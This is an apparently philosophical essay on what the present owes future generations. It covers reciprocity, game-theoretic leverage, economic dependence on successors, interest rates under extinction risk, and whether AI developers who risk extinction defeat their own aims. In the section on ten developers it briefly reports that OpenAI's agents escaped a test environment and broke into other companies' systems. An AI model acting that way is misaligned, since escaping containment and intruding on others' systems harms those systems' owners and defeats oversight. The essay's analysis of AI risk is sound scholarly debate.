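Reciprocity might still give us duties concerning later people if we owe those duties to one another. Meijers and Wolters suggest how. If Scheffler is right, people alive now need successors to lead lives they find worthwhile. Many philosophers think that justice requires us to protect one another's ability to pursue a good life. It seems to follow that we owe it to our contemporaries to look after future generations. Suppose a factory's waste is slowly making a whole country infertile. The owners wrong the people who want children, and also the organ builder whose craft will die out and the researcher whose treatment will have no patients.

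This argument avoids most of the difficulties with Scheffler's reasons of reciprocity. The organ builder and the factory's owners live at the same time, so they can benefit each other, and he can complain or take them to court if they ignore his interests. The argument also doesn't depend on posthumous benefits, or on a solution to the puzzles about how to compare populations of different people. Meijers and Wolters add that the duties it supports are *regarding* future people and not *to* them. These duties resemble the duty not to poison a neighbour's dog, on the view that poisoning it would wrong only the neighbour.

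As with the neighbour's dog, leaving out the victim seems wrong. Meijers and Wolters themselves compare Scheffler's approach to a theory that explains why the rich have reasons of their own to end poverty. The rich may well have such reasons, but they look trivial beside the fact that people are starving. The duty also covers only what people alive today need from the future. If waste buried in 2030 is certain to leak in 3000, hardly anybody's present plans will suffer, so the argument gives us little reason to choose a safer site.

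Christie Hartley's contribution to the special section deals better with the leak. She accepts that we cannot work together with people we will never meet, and uses a non-comparative idea of reciprocity instead. As Gentile and Sacconi summarise her argument, citizens of a liberal democracy share the project of maintaining a community in which free and equal people respect each other. They expect later people to inherit this project, and know that those people will have the same claim as they do not to be sacrificed for others' benefit. Anyone loyal to the project must therefore consider how present policies will affect later people. On this view, the people the leak would poison count because they will inherit the project and have that claim, not because we need them.

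Hartley's argument still starts from what living citizens owe one another, so it extends reciprocity to future people only indirectly. It gives us a better reason to protect the people of the year 3000 than anything they could do for us. But it gives the old Fellow no reason to think they will have done anything for him, so he could accept it and still complain.

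## Whether successors have leverage over the people before them

People sometimes treat others well so that the others will keep doing something for them. Suppose Ben feeds Ana's cat partly because she might otherwise stop feeding his. Ana has leverage over Ben, meaning that she can change what he does by making her response depend on his actions. If later generations had leverage over us, even a selfish person would have a reason to leave them a decent world. Many of us want later generations to continue our projects, which gives them something to bargain with, but they may have no way to make their continuing those projects depend on how we treat them.

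### A game with two moves

Suppose predecessors first decide whether to provide for their successors, for instance by building sea walls and keeping universities open. The successors then decide whether to continue or drop a project that the predecessors cared about. Providing lowers the predecessors' payoff by 3 and raises the successors' by, say, 6. Continuing the project lowers the successors' payoff by 1 and raises the predecessors' by 5. (A hedonist would count only the predecessors' pleasure in expecting the project to continue.) Each cell of the table lists the predecessors' payoff first.

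| | Successors continue | Successors drop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessors provide | 2, 5 | −3, 6 |
| Predecessors do not provide | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the successors will continue the project only when provided for, the predecessors should provide, because they will then get 2 instead of 0. But the successors choose last, when the sea walls either exist or don't, and continuing leaves them 1 worse off either way. If they care only about themselves, they will drop the project whatever the predecessors did. Predecessors who foresee this will not give up the 3 needed to provide for them. Both sides then end up with 0, although both would have preferred the outcome in which the predecessors get 2 and the successors get 5.

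If successors could promise to continue the project in return for sea walls, their predecessors would have no reason to believe them, because successors would gain by breaking the promise. Threatening to drop the project unless the walls were built would also give predecessors no reason to build them, because successors would drop the project either way.

Corvino, in *Why we need future generations*, cites Stephen Gardiner's "pure intergenerational problem", in which all generations after the first would gain if everyone cooperated, yet each does better by free-riding on those that follow. Contemporaries can solve similar problems by signing a contract or dealing with each other repeatedly, but people whose lives do not overlap can do neither.

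Successors have leverage over selfish predecessors only if being provided for makes them much more likely to continue the project. Let *p* be the probability that they continue it if the predecessors have provided for them, and *q* the probability that they continue it otherwise. Providing gains the predecessors 5(*p* − *q*) in expected benefit and loses them 3, so it leaves them better off only if *p* − *q* is greater than 0.6. If successors were 90 per cent likely to continue after good treatment and 70 per cent likely after bad, the difference would be only 0.2. Selfish predecessors would then build no sea walls, even though the project would probably continue.

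### What could make their response depend on ours

Gratitude could create a large enough gap between *p* and *q*. Suppose that successors get a pleasure worth 2 from completing the work of people who looked after them, but none from completing the work of people who neglected them. Continuing then leaves them better off by 1 in the first case and worse off by 1 in the second, so they will continue the work only of people who looked after them. But predecessors have to predict these feelings a century or more ahead. Gratitude also depends on motives, and people in 2150 may not feel grateful to a generation that built sea walls so that someone would maintain its statues. A generation is also made up of many people, so the cancer researcher could pay her share of the walls and still see the coast flood because her neighbours refused to pay theirs.

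A norm of remembrance would rely less on feelings. Suppose each generation continues the previous one's project if, and only if, the previous generation provided for it and followed the same rule. A generation that complies gives up 3 to provide for the next and 1 to continue the previous one's project, and gets 5 when the next generation continues its own, for a net gain of 1. If it neglects either duty, the next generation will drop its project and save 1. Nobody has to be grateful, just as workers may pay for other people's pensions solely because they expect one themselves.

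The norm is fragile, however. If people expect the next generation to ignore it, they have no selfish reason to follow it, so forgetting the dead is just as stable a pattern as honouring them. The norm would also collapse if people knew which generation would be the last. That generation would have nobody to continue its projects, so it would gain nothing by honouring its predecessors. The generation before it would then gain nothing by complying either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, back to the present one.

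Successors will continue some projects for their own benefit. If a cancer treatment is worth 3 to the people of 2106, they will develop it however the people of 2026 treated them, provided they are able to. Then *p* and *q* are both 1, and the predecessors get their 5 either way, so they have no selfish reason to do more. Successors therefore have least leverage through the projects that are most useful to them. They could more credibly refuse to repair a monument or keep a donor's name on a university, since they would lose nothing by refusing.

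Predecessors can also change the game in their own favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can create conditions that make it burdensome for later people to abandon a project, as when planners lay out a city around a motorway. Suppose the predecessors can give up 2 to ensure that successors would lose 2 by dropping their project. The successors will then continue it, because they lose only 1 by doing so. The predecessors come out 3 ahead, compared with 2 if they had provided for successors who reward them. Predecessors can therefore put pressure on successors in this game, even when successors cannot put any on them.

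### Ruined successors

People whose coast has flooded and whose schools have closed may be unable to continue any project, and people who are never born certainly can't. Suppose successors would gladly continue the project but can't without help. The predecessors then get a payoff of 2 if they provide that help and 0 if they don't, so they should provide it, just as if the successors had made a credible threat.

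This creates the same incentive as leverage, but it is not leverage. A violinist's accompanist has leverage over her because he can refuse to play until she pays him. If she leaves her violin out in the rain and can no longer play it, the violin has no leverage over her, because her own carelessness caused the loss.

An accompanist can demand more than his bus fare to the concert, and he can walk out if the violinist insults him, though he is able to play. Successors who could really make continuation conditional might likewise hold out for help that places a burden of almost 5 on the predecessors. But if the predecessors only need to avoid ruining their successors, they gain nothing by giving more help than the successors need to be able to do the work. The risk of incapacity also does not protect successors who are treated badly but are still fit for work.

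Later generations can't use their own ruin as leverage over us the way a hunger striker can. He has leverage only because he decides to stop eating and can offer to start again. People in 2150 can't make us that offer, and people who are never born decide nothing. If successors are unable to continue their predecessors' projects, that is therefore a loss the predecessors bring on themselves. The loss may still be large, and a theory that appeals to self-interest can use it.

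### Corvino's economic argument

Corvino's theory relies on a loss of this kind, although he describes it as a bargain. He traces four areas in which the economy depends on expected successors.

One example is research and development, which companies fund partly for the sake of customers who do not exist yet. Corvino cites a McKinsey estimate that the world spent about $2.9 trillion on it in 2019, and says that many drug, car and aerospace companies put more than 20 per cent of their profits back into it. Another example is long-term investment in shares. People who bought Amazon shares for $18 each in 1997 were betting on what the company would sell decades later, and Corvino attributes much of the company's later value to demand from people born after that date. This seems exaggerated, because he was writing in 2021, when nobody born after the sale was older than twenty-four.

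Corvino's best example is debt. Between 1988 and 1994, more than 15,000 workers built the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France at a cost of £9.5 billion. Private investors paid for it, 80 per cent through debt, in return for the right to run it for 55 years, which the governments later extended to 99. The company paid its first dividend in 2009. Corvino says that in a sense unborn people paid the workers in advance, because investors expected later generations to travel through the tunnel. Governments also justify many public works by their benefits to later citizens, and borrow on the assumption that later taxpayers will take over the debt.

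His argument then runs:

1. Living people can make unborn people better or worse off.
2. Living people gain economically now if they can reasonably expect that later people will exist and be able to carry on projects that span generations.
3. So the living and the unborn can benefit each other, and the living have an interest in keeping the arrangement going.
4. The living should therefore leave later people well enough off to carry on these projects. Corvino calls this minimum *transgenerational sufficiency*.
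5. This holds only as long as the cost to the living is no greater than what they gain from the expectation.

Corvino thinks the minimum is higher now than it was before industry and modern finance, when most private businesses planned only a short way ahead, and he expects it to keep rising. He admits that this is an unusual bargain, because unborn people can't refuse an offer.

### The sun that explodes in 2100

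The examples mostly concern people whose lives overlap. Someone who was twenty when the workers finished the tunnel could have used it for 55 years by the age of seventy-five. To extend the argument to people we will never meet, Corvino imagines astrophysicists discovering that the sun will explode in 2100. He asks whether this would affect millennials, born between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, most of whom would be dead by then.

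He thinks it would. By 2070, the people born between 2010 and 2030 would be running the economy. They would have had few children, and hardly anyone would give them long-term loans with only thirty years left before the explosion. Since they could not get credit, they would have little reason to honour the debts of earlier generations. Lenders would therefore start to withdraw long before the explosion. A millennial deciding in 2040 whether to buy a bond would realise she might be unable to sell it in 2070, so she would spend the money instead. Research and public works would shrink for the same reason.

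This is the same unravelling that destroys the norm of remembrance. It shows that living people can depend economically on generations they will never meet, but it shows less about how well off those generations need to be. The millennial needs somebody to buy her bond in 2070, and that buyer needs to expect later buyers, but none of them needs the people of 2150 to be happy. A modest loss to people that far ahead would reach her only through several generations of lenders, and she might not notice it.

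### Half a degree of warming

Corvino considers a similar objection about climate change. Perhaps self-interest gives the living a reason to prevent a catastrophe but not to limit global warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C, because successors in the warmer world could still do what the living need from them. Corvino admits that if his theory left out the most important real case of harm to later generations, this would be "a rather poor result".

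He replies that half a degree matters a great deal. In one study he cites, projected average income per head in 2100 is about 5 per cent lower at 2°C than at 1.5°C, and another suggests losses of 10 to 20 per cent in many tropical and subtropical countries. Successors would have to spend more on repairing damage and adapting to the heat, and so would have to abandon some of our projects. We cannot know which ones, so all long-term investment would become riskier. He also cites a European Central Bank stress test in which firms highly exposed to natural disasters became 37 per cent more likely to default by 2050 if nobody limited climate change.

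The reply isn't convincing. If income per head grew by 1.5 per cent a year until 2100, it would roughly triple, and people who lost 5 per cent of it would still be almost three times as rich as we are and could easily keep the Channel Tunnel open. The figure of 37 per cent compares some climate policy with none, not 1.5°C with 2°C. The uncertainty about which projects successors would drop is a better point, but an investor can deal with a small risk by asking for a slightly higher return. The likely losses in poor tropical countries are among the excellent reasons to prevent that half degree of warming, but they matter mainly to the people who will suffer them and may hardly affect a pension fund in Frankfurt.

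### Paying for an expectation, and only for the minimum

The economic benefits, like the researcher's wages and confidence, depend on what people now believe. Suppose a government learned that a buried chemical would make everyone infertile by 2060 and suppressed the report. Its bonds would keep their price and its laboratories would keep their funding. If it instead quietly removed the chemical before anyone else had heard of it, investors would not pay more for its bonds. Someone who wants only the benefits of people expecting successors therefore has a reason to protect successors when others are watching, and to hide the danger when hiding it costs less than removing it.

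Corvino could answer that he means a *reasonable* expectation, and that it's hard to fool everyone in a financial system for long. This helps with dangers that will become obvious within the life of a loan, but not with waste that will leak in 2300, which no lender has a reason to investigate. Investors' expectations could also be reasonable, based on good evidence, and still turn out to be false.

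The argument also justifies very little beyond the minimum. Corvino himself says that once the living have secured it, they have no reason to give up more of their own consumption to make successors their equals. The minimum may also be compatible with serious injustice, since a small ruling class that kept everyone else in servitude might still repay old debts on time and fund plenty of research. And the living sometimes gain at their successors' expense, as when a government relies on expected successors to repay fifty-year borrowing that funds this year's tax cut.

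Some people today do have leverage over a negligent government. A fund manager can refuse to buy its fifty-year bonds until it repairs its sea walls. She can change her mind, and the government can see what she wants. She protects later people to the extent that their ability to pay affects her returns. If later people influence us through the economy, they do so through people like her, so it helps to know whether investors react to the prospect of human extinction.

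### Interest rates and expected extinction

Economists have a simple reason to expect that investors would react. The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Suppose a lender would normally accept 2 per cent, but comes to believe there is a 1 per cent chance that nobody will be alive next year to collect. She now needs about 3 per cent to be equally willing to lend. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) express the general relation as

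r = ρ + g/σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift consumption over time. A risk of extinction raises *ρ*. With *ρ* at 1 per cent, *g* at 1 per cent and *σ* at 1, the real rate is 2 per cent. An extra 1 per cent risk of extinction each year would raise it to about 3 per cent.

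Investors' expectations about extinction are hard to infer from interest rates, because faster growth also raises *r* in the equation. If advanced AI raised growth to 30 per cent a year, the same figures would give a real rate of 31 per cent. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to be dead. In an earlier online version of their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either investors expected neither outcome soon or market prices were badly wrong.

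Later evidence is harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around each of thirty dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released AI models. Average yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) explains that theory predicts the opposite, higher long-term rates, if investors expect either complete abundance or extinction.

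In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average fall in yields would mean either that investors had lowered their estimate of the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.098 percentage points, or that they expected slightly slower growth. Other models explain the fall without either change. In Caleb Maresca's model, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate drops almost to zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). According to Andrews and Farboodi, this happens because the gains go to people who own risky assets, while those who set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. AI progress might also make US government debt safer by improving public finances. So the fall in yields does not show that investors think extinction has become less likely, let alone that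 they are indifferent to it.

Evidence about saving is more direct. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, proposed that a greater threat of war shortens people's planning horizons and so makes them less willing to put off consumption. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, Slemrod found that the threat had a large and statistically significant effect on private saving in the United States, but did not regard this finding as conclusive. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from 1990 to compare individuals. They found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for many other differences between them. The fear was common. Russett and Slemrod cite Gallup polls in which 52 per cent of Americans in 1983, and 29 per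 cent in 1989, put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 per cent or more.

These findings fit Corvino's view that people invest less when they expect a shorter future. But a nuclear war would have killed the savers as well as their successors, and people also plan less for the future when only their own lives are at stake. Chow and colleagues report that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Their own shorter life expectancy is enough to explain this. To find out how much people depend economically on successors, researchers would need a threat that leaves today's adults their full lifespans, like Corvino's exploding sun. In the simplest version of the standard model, this threat would not affect the value of a bond that matures in 2060, because there would still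 be people to collect the money. Corvino's argument predicts that the bond would lose value anyway, because the economic trouble would spread backwards from 2100.

### The wish to be remembered well

Successors can influence some predecessors more easily by remembering them well or badly than by continuing or abandoning their projects. Praise takes very little effort, and many people enjoy blaming those who left them a mess, so successors have a motive to treat good and bad predecessors differently. This avoids much of the difficulty in the two-move game, at least for predecessors who care about their reputation.

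Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, tested whether thinking about one's legacy changes behaviour. In a pilot study of 245 Americans, they measured how much participants cared about leaving a legacy, then offered them a chance to win $10 and asked how much they would give to an environmental charity if they won. The quarter who cared most about their legacy offered $3.41 on average, and the quarter who cared least offered $1.75. This doesn't show that caring about their legacy made people more generous, since generous people may care more about both their legacy and charity.

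The researchers then ran an experiment with 312 other people. They asked half of them to write a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for, and gave the others no essay to write. The results were:

| Measure | No essay | Legacy essay | Size of effect (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation out of $10 | $2.31 | $3.34 | 0.34 |
| Share who donated anything | 61% | 70% | not given |
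| Intention to act on climate change (1 to 6) | 2.73 | 3.05 | 0.36 |
| Belief in climate change and sense of responsibility for it (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 5.39 | 0.23 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. People who spent six and a half minutes writing the essay offered about 45 per cent more money than a control group that wrote nothing, but the design leaves it unclear why. The instructions asked them to think about how they would have a positive impact on future generations, for example by teaching others, which could make someone feel generous without making her care about her reputation. A control group that wrote about something else, such as helping a friend, would have been more informative. The researchers tested whether a stronger wish to leave a legacy explained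 the larger donations, and found only weak evidence that it did.

Zaval and colleagues ran their own follow-up experiments, which suggested that the essay may change behaviour only where people feel they have some control over the outcome. They left open how long the effect lasts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Thinking About Your Death May Prompt You to Save the Planet* describes a study with similar findings, in which reminders of death activated a "legacy motive" that favoured leaving resources for later people. Zaval and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that people were more concerned about their legacy when they thought of global warming as a burden on future generations than when they thought of benefits. This suggests that the fear of being remembered badly may be particularly effective.

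Even so, successors can't use this influence as Ana uses hers over Ben. They can't tell us what they will praise, or offer to forgive us if we change course. When historians in 2150 condemn the people of 2026, it will be too late to make those people behave better. We can respond only to our own guess about what successors will think, and we may guess too favorably. The cancer researcher might do a good deal to deserve their respect, but they have no such influence over a colleague who doesn't care what they think. People who caused human extinction would lose any hope of being remembered well, but nobody would be left to blame them.

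## Whether AI developers who risk extinction defeat their own aims

Because later people cannot make credible threats, they can restrain us only through what we already want. This matters most for people who build advanced AI while believing that it might cause human extinction, since they seem to be gambling with something they rely on. The argument against them runs:

1. AI developers want their work to matter.
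2. It can matter in the way they want only if humanity continues.
3. Their work makes it more likely that humanity will end.
4. So their work threatens its own point.

An action can put an aim at risk without defeating it. A farmer who sows early may lose the seed to frost, but early sowing may still give him the best harvest on average. To show that developers defeat their own aims by risking extinction, a critic must also show that the expected damage to those aims is greater than the expected benefit.

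In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit distinguished two ways in which a theory about what we have reason to do can defeat itself. A theory is individually self-defeating if someone who successfully follows it achieves the aims it gives him less well than he would have otherwise. It is collectively self-defeating if everyone achieves these aims less well when all successfully follow it than when nobody does. The distinction also applies to conduct. A man who fishes his own pond with dynamite defeats his own aim, because he soon has no fish. In a fleet that is emptying the sea, each crew may be right that it catches more by going out every day, yet every crew would catch more if they all went out less.

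### What developers say they want

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explains that he has worked on AI for twelve years because he believes it could greatly improve human life. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, speed up economic growth and revive democracy. His reasons are partly personal. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that was untreatable fifty years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that he began as a biologist and moved into AI because he came to think it would speed up the search for treatments.

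In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They open with the hope that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", but warn that this is not guaranteed (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

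These texts support the claim that developers want their work to matter, though people have reasons to describe their own motives favorably. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers of an interview to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her, according to Smartmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Some developers may mainly want money or fame. They could spend the money before an extinction, but lasting fame would require people to survive and remember them.

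The claim that AI developers' work matters only if humanity continues has less support. Most of the patients whom AI might cure by 2036 are already alive, so developers who want to cure them could succeed even if no more children were born, as in the infertility scenario. But an AI catastrophe would probably kill the patients along with everyone else, as the asteroid does in the doomsday scenario, and developers would then fail even if they cared nothing for later generations.

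Later generations matter to the argument if the catastrophe comes late. If AI cured most diseases by 2035 and humanity ended in 2090, a developer who wanted only to help his contemporaries would have largely succeeded. Amodei hopes for more, because he wants AI to be the latest in "a long line of technological miracles" and presumably wants that line to continue.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

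AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its newest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers' median estimate of the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10 per cent, and their average was 18.3 per cent. When the group combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and an average of 16.2 per cent for the 2023 survey.

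AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about a tenth of the recipients replied. It thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because they now publish less in the journals and conferences from which it took names. The results can depend heavily on who chooses to answer. When the audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question before the discussion began, the median answer was a 40 to 60 per cent chance.

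The survey question also covers outcomes other than extinction. If AI permanently took control but left humans alive, the cancer researcher might still have patients in 2106, though the AI might not let anyone treat them. And the answers concern AI as a whole, whereas developers need to know how much their own work adds to the risk.

Some people inside the companies have given similar or higher figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Smartmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, a figure he finds absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares it to a coin toss. Nobody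 can check these figures against past cases, so they are best read as a sign of how worried these people are.

### When the gamble pays

Suppose that 60 of the 100 units of value in a developer's life depend on successors, as in the first set of invented numbers used earlier for the dependence of each generation on the next. All the numbers here are illustrative. A 10 per cent risk of extinction costs her 6 units on average. Her work brings her a gain only in the other 90 per cent of cases, so the gain must be more than 6.7 to outweigh the risk, because 0.9 × 6.7 is about 6. Extinction would probably also cut her own life short. If her remaining years are worth another 20, she stands to lose 80, and the gain must be more than 8.9. In general, a gain of *G* is enough if

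G > pL/(1 − p)

where *p* is the risk and *L* is what she would lose.

| Risk of extinction | Gain needed if she would lose 60 | Gain needed if she would lose 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 20 | 26.7 |
| 50% | 60 | 80 |

At the survey's median of 10 per cent, a developer who finds the work fascinating and believes it will save many lives could easily gain 9 units, so she would not defeat her own aims by taking the risk. If she shared Irving's view that the chance is about one in two, the work would have to add 80 units to a life worth 100, which few careers could do.

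This comparison is only between launching now and never building the system, but she may also be able to wait. Suppose launching now carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, which would be a loss of 80 for her, and otherwise brings her a gain of 20. On average she comes out 10 ahead, since 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10. If five more years of safety research would halve the risk and reduce her gain only to 18, waiting would leave her 13.1 ahead on average. She would then defeat her own aims by hurrying, even though launching now is better for her than never launching. Amodei makes a similar case for slowing down. He believes that even an extra year or two of work on making AI systems safer could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

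### Ten developers

Now suppose there are ten developers instead of one. Each who goes ahead adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction and gains 2 units whatever happens, perhaps in salary and interesting work. As before, 60 units of each developer's life depend on successors, leaving aside the remaining years. The table shows how one developer fares compared with a world in which all ten hold back.

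| | The other nine hold back | The other nine go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| She holds back | 0 | −5.4 |
| She goes ahead | +1.4 | −4 |

Each developer is 1.4 better off if she goes ahead, whatever the others do, because she gains 2 and loses only 0.6 from the extra percentage point of risk. But if all ten go ahead for this reason, the risk is 10 per cent, and each gains 2 but loses 6. Together they defeat their own aims, though none does so individually, because each ends up 4 worse off than if they had all held back.

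Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies. The article appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

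In the example, a penalty of more than 1.4 for going ahead would make holding back the better choice for each developer. Amodei's three-step plan could help make such an arrangement possible. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman promised to match it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the general direction correct, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

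Critics think the plan asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the offer was serious. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and reckons that Amodei is offering to slow down to about 85. Amodei himself called the 14-day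 delay a small first step and an experiment.

According to Smartmania, Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. Whether stopping alone would serve a company's aims depends partly on how much risk the company adds. A developer who adds four percentage points of risk instead of one loses 2.4 by going ahead and gains 2, so she has reason to stop whatever the others do. This may be true of a company far ahead of its rivals, but probably isn't true of one in the middle of the field.

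### Developers who need no human successors

A developer can also avoid the argument by denying that his work needs humanity to continue, perhaps because he cares little about posterity. If nothing in his life depends on successors, he would lose only his remaining years to extinction. Those are worth 20, so a gain of about 2.2 is enough to justify a 10 per cent risk. An elderly developer would need less. The argument cannot persuade anyone who thinks this way, though it would be odd for such a person to sign a letter about a dramatically better future.

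Another developer may want successors but not mind whether they are human. If he thinks AI systems could preserve half of what he relies on successors for, he would lose 30 units through extinction instead of 60. His loss is smaller only if the catastrophe leaves heirs who care about what he valued. An AI system that killed everyone in pursuit of a goal its makers never intended probably wouldn't care about those things. AI heirs also couldn't fulfil medical aims such as Amodei's, which require patients.

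### Developers who expect to live for centuries

A developer might accept that she needs humanity to continue and that her work endangers it, but still think the gamble worthwhile because success would give her a far longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written for decades about the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than human beings), considers whether the same gamble could be worthwhile for everyone now alive. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He thinks launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because we will all die anyway, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

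He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could make everyone as safe from death as a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country now is, about 0.07 per cent of people would die each year, and a person could expect to live roughly another 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone. Launching then increases life expectancy if

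(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any risk below about 97 per cent. This result denies the claim that the expected damage outweighs the expected benefit. It also makes successors less necessary, because someone who lived to 1,400 could finish her own cancer research and meet the patients.

The figure of 97 per cent assumes that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom discounts future years at 3 per cent annually. If we apply that rate to the simple choice between launching now and never launching, the 40 expected years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 about 33, so the acceptable risk falls to about 44 per cent. The acceptable risk would be 33 per cent if future years were not discounted but the gain were only 20 years of life instead of 1,360.

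Bostrom's model can be extended to include how much living people depend on successors. If a person expects to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, and values humanity's future as much as 60 extra years of life, the totals become 100 and 1,460. The highest risk of extinction she would accept then falls only from 97 to 93 per cent. But many people might think 1,400 years only twice as good for them as 40. Such a person would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent if she ignored successors, and up to 29 per cent if she valued humanity's future 1.5 times as much as 40 years of her own life. Including successors therefore changes the acceptable risk little for people who want to live for many centuries, but more for everyone else.

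*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and suggests that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the total risk, presumably because people who can launch more safely may also launch sooner.

When Bostrom allows for safety research in his models, he often finds that developers should wait before launching, usually for no more than a few years. The wait should be longest when research makes AI safer at a moderate pace. If research works quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait for little benefit. In many cases he favours developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely, because researchers will learn most once they can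 study the system itself. Even someone who cares only about living as long as possible could therefore defeat her own aims by skipping this pause, although Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as by driving the work into secret or military programmes.

Bostrom also says that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy. He considers only the interests of people who exist now and leaves those of possible later generations for another paper.

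### Developers who think they reduce the risk

Many developers accept that AI could cause extinction but deny that their own work makes this more likely. If a rival would build the same system a month later, a company that stops gives up its gain and leaves the risk almost unchanged. Amodei goes further in his November essay, rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their systems, and that Anthropic lowers it by showing that responsible methods are practical, so that competitors copy them. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely is impossible. Nanda likewise says he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduces the risks.

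If such a claim is true of a developer, the argument fails for that developer. A company that lowers the total risk from 12 to 10 per cent saves each of its staff an expected 1.2 of the 60 units that depend on successors, besides whatever they gain from the work. But a careful company can also speed up other developers. Amodei admits that leading the industry "accelerates the field", but thinks that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy overall. We can't observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, so the claim is hard to test, and people who enjoy their work have a motive to believe it.

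The appeal to rivals also looks weaker when every developer makes it. Each of the ten can truthfully say that the other nine would go ahead without her. This is a good answer to the charge that she individually defeats her own aims, but it only restates the problem the ten face collectively.

A related reply is that AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. Suppose that building it carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction but removes three-quarters of all other risk. If other dangers would otherwise give humanity a 20 per cent chance of extinction, the total falls to 14.5 per cent. If the other dangers come to only 5 per cent, the total rises to about 11 per cent. Building superintelligence lowers the total only if the other dangers exceed about 13 per cent, so this reply works only if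 they are at least as great as the danger from AI. Even then, it is a reason to build superintelligence at some point, and a reason to hurry only if the other dangers are growing faster than researchers can make AI safe. AI may also increase some of those dangers in the meantime, and Amodei fears that it will help bioterrorists.

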